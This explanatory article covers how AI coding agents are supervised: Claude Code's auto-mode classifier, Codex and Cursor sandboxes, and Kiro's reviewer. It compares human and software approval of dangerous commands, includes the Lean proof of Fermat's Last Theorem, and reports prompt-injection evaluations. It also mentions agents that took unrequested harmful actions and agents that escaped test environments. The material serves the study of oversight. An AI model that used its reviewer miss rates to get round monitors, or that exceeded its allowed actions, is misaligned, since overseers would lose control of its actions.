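The "don't ask" mode is one of the strictest, because the software refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. The agent never interrupts anyone, so it has a lot of autonomy, but its action space is small. Users can also add rules, and a rule that forbids a tool blocks it in every mode, including bypass.

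### How auto mode decides

The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, affect systems it does not recognise, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. In September 2026, the actions it blocked by default included releases to production, mass deletion of cloud storage, and `terraform destroy`, the command behind one of the data losses of early 2026. It also blocked the agent from merging a pull request that no person had approved.

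Suppose the online shop's employee asks Claude Code to correct the yen prices. The classifier lets the agent edit the code and run the tests. If the agent then tries to release the new version to the live shop, the classifier should block it, because she asked only for a correction. Her wording matters more than in Manual mode because it helps determine what the agent may do while she is away.

Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and automated reviewers in general miss some harmful actions.

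### Defaults in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach while it runs. As of June 2026, Codex could by default edit files and run commands in the project's folder but had no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It asked the user for permission to go beyond these limits. A customer could switch on a reviewing agent to answer these requests instead.

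Cursor combines the two approaches. Commands on a trusted list run immediately, and other commands run in a sandbox where possible. A classifier reviews the rest. This setup became the recommended default on 29 May 2026, a week after Cursor stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Product | Sandbox by default | Who reviews a request to go further |
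|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, but users can add one | A classifier |
| Codex (June 2026) | Yes, without network access | The user |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can run in one | A classifier, and in some cases the user |

A sandbox can limit a command without interpreting it. If the network is off, no command can send the shop's customer list anywhere. But a sandbox can't separate sensible edits from foolish ones inside the project's folder. A classifier can take an action's purpose into account, but it has to predict the action's effect, which is hard when the effect depends on something outside the command's text. Cursor's classifier can therefore read files, such as a script that a command is about to run.

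OpenAI's recommended settings for Codex also depend on whether changes can be undone. For folders under version control, where earlier versions of the files are recoverable, OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit and run commands by itself. For other folders, it recommends read-only access.

### 97% of requests and 61% of plans

Anthropic made the change mainly because people had stopped making real decisions about individual actions. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. But when Claude presented a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

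Amazon found nearly the same approval rate for its coding agent Kiro. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week of command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls and users approved 97.1% of the requests. At these rates, a task with 1,000 tool calls would stop for approval 158 times, and the user would refuse about five of those requests.

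A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 990, or 99%, while someone who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100%. The two rates are too close for a company to tell from them which kind of reviewer it has.

Results from Kiro's software reviewer give some reason to think that most requests really are fine. The reviewer checks every action that a customer's rules do not cover. During a week of use inside Amazon, it approved about 97% of these actions, sent 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. It approved about as often as people did, and fatigue cannot explain its approvals, though it may also be too lenient.

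The 39% is better evidence that people read plans. A plan describes the intended result in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what she wants. The employee can see at once that a plan to change every currency goes too far, but she may not be able to judge a single command for searching files. She also has only one plan to read instead of 158 requests.

Still, rejecting a plan is different from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, a user who turns down a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and describes what to change. Many of the 39% may therefore be requests for an extra test or a simpler approach to a plan that wasn't dangerous. The figure suggests that people are good at steering the work at this stage, but it isn't evidence that they would notice a harmful step in a long plan, and the analysts in Anthropic's earlier trial usually went along with the option their agent favoured.

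### People and software review the same commands

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the on-screen text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, so approving it had no effect. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

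华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives enough of the counts to work out how the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, so adding a person who clicks through every request would have improved safety very little. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not depend on the length of the session.

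The testers had less at stake than a developer working on her own company's database, so people may be more careful in real use. A catch rate also doesn't account for false alarms. A program that blocked every action would catch every dangerous one. Kiro's record suggests that a reviewer does not need to block many actions, but nobody has tested Kiro's reviewer on the same dangerous commands.

In this test, people let through 910 dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. That advantage shrinks if auto mode leads people to use agents more. A developer who uses auto mode to give an agent eight times as much work of the same kind would see about as many dangerous actions as before.

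Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with the deletion of production database records at 7. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions, including those not flagged, could be much lower.

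The comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where the same mistake does more damage, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the mode. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, since teams that rely heavily on agents may be more likely to choose auto mode.

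A better argument for auto mode is that many people were not reviewing actions anyway, so a classifier that catches most dangerous actions gives them a check they didn't have. According to 华尔街见闻, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and nearly half of those had a rule so broad that it allowed almost anything. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started without approvals.

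Auto mode leaves fewer decisions to people, which may help them take the remaining ones seriously. At Amazon, the software reviewed about 30% of actions and referred 2% of those to the user, or six per 1,000 actions. Kiro also goes back to asking the user, and gives the reason, after three consecutive steps with a blocked action. These decisions are harder than the ones people used to click through. It is still unclear whether people make them well, because the study with paid testers did not cover this arrangement.

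### Software approval reaches the pull request

Software can now also approve finished changes. When Anthropic first sold its code review agents, they could comment on a pull request but not approve it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a newer check in which a company writes a policy for each part of its repository. The policy can set how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve one.

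The shop could let Claude approve corrections to its help pages but require two people for any change to the payment code. If a pull request affects both, the stricter rule applies. The check reads the policy from the main version of the project, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules for its own approval.

This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, as long as someone can tell in advance which files are harmless. The yen error was in a few lines of code for displaying prices, but it showed customers a hundredth of the real price. If a shop treated its display code as harmless, agents could write and approve such a change with no person involved after the original request.

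### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

With fewer interruptions, people can leave agents alone for longer. A developer at Nuro, quoted in Anthropic's announcement, described starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished pull requests in the morning. A mathematics project took 11 days.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

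for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and took experts months to check. In August 2026 Claude produced the first complete version that a computer can check, as Anthropic announced the following month.

The proof is in Lean, a programming language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A proof for human readers skips steps that seem obvious, but Lean needs all of them. Mathematicians expected this work to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it between 7 and 17 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

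The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that they also duplicated each other's work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, had designed with colleagues at Columbia. The platform helped in three ways:

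- It kept a map of which theorems depended on which others, so an agent could choose a useful one that nobody had proved yet.
- It stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof, which made Lean's checking faster.
- It described every theorem in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse existing results.

The map also partly resolves Cotra's doubt about whether anyone can split a long project cleanly. Once agents have stated a theorem precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it. Few companies could divide their work so exactly, because work such as a marketing campaign has no equivalent of a theorem that is either proved or not.

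Peng gave only occasional instructions during the run, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. He could not have supervised every step, because just reading the 30,300 theorem statements, without their proofs, would have taken him 63 eight-hour days at one statement per minute.

The project still depended on people. Peng chose the goal, mathematicians had already written the proof that Claude followed (a simplified version of Wiles's argument), and people replaced the first setup after it failed. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task said the result taught nothing about mathematics but showed what this kind of checking could now do.

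The work was expensive because the agents produced about six billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem they proved. Smaller projects are possible without a laboratory's budget. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to produce a checked proof of a theorem about sums of three prime numbers.

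### Why checkable results suit long autonomy

A long proof would be a poor task for an unattended agent if nobody could check the steps automatically. Suppose that only one in 10,000 theorems contained an undetected error. The chance that all 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof were correct would be

(1 − 0.0001)²⁹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Lean changes this because it rejects a faulty step as soon as an agent submits it. In terms of the earlier formula for compounding errors, the share of errors that agents can repair is close to 100%. A rejected proof also does no harm, and the agent can simply try again.

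Lean does not check whether a theorem means what its author intended. An agent could define a term wrongly and then prove something true but useless. This risk was small for Fermat's Last Theorem because people needed to check only the final statement. A program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library, and Lean confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Because both checks passed, a wrong definition somewhere in the 13 million lines cannot make the theorem false.

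Ordinary software has weaker checks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, without active human intervention. The work took almost 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. That is a demanding test, but a compiler that handles Linux correctly may still make mistakes on another program.

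The shop's work is less like mathematics because no short statement defines a good website. An agent could spend 11 days redesigning the site and pass every test, and customers might still find it confusing. The owner would have to check the work herself, preferably well before the 11 days are up. The Fermat proof is therefore strong evidence that agents can work productively for more than a week, but weak evidence that companies can leave them alone for that long on other tasks.

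### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Long projects usually involve several agents. A team can be safer than a single agent because more of its members could notice a problem, but not if each agent leaves the problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in human groups.

A simple calculation shows how this can outweigh the advantage of numbers. Suppose a single agent has a 90% chance of checking for a backup before it changes a database. In a team of five, each agent checks with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them checks is

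1 − (1 − q)⁵.

If every agent stayed as careful as before, this would be almost 100%. If each assumed that another agent had probably checked, and *q* fell to 20%, it would be only 67%. The team becomes less safe than the single agent once *q* drops below about 37%.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that it helped to name one agent as the safety lead or to have a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The first two remedies probably work because they make it clear who has to do what, whereas a group chat gives every agent another place to mention a problem without acting on it.

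The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem also did better once they had a shared record of what remained to be done, though without it they had wasted work rather than caused harm.

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier also reviews each message from one agent to another before it is delivered. This may catch a harmful instruction, but it would not catch an agent that sends no message because it expects another agent to act.

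### How Anthropic estimated the share of research led by Claude

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic's own models, rather than people, rated how much of the work Claude led.

"Led" does not mean unattended, since people still supervised the work.

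Claude models might rate Claude too generously, but the low February estimate limits how much of the increase this can explain. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with even 5% of the work that people led, that estimate would have been about 5% or higher. Unless the raters became more generous or the work became harder to classify, most of the rise must be real. The level is less certain than the trend because "leading" a project is a matter of judgment, and another company might define it differently.

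### Prompt injection in August 2026

Longer unattended work gives an agent more chances to read hostile text. With the August change, Anthropic published results from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, which tested coding agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios. No attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against Codex with its automatic reviewer.

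Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. But there were only 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at the same one tend to end the same way. Counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 4%. Real attackers may also try attacks outside these 72 scenarios.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, examined the reviewing model more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses this exposed, auto mode missed 7% of a separate set of attacks, down from 12%. The complete system lets through a smaller share, partly because agents often ignore planted instructions before the reviewer has to stop anything. If an agent followed 1% of such instructions and the reviewer independently missed 7% of the resulting actions, 0.07% of the planted instructions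 would succeed.

These results are for coding agents, whereas the shop's refund agent reads email from strangers all day. If it had a 5.83% chance of obeying each hostile message, it would have a 70% chance of obeying at least one of 20. A $50 refund cap would still limit the loss on each refund.

After agents got out of test environments, OpenAI stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).
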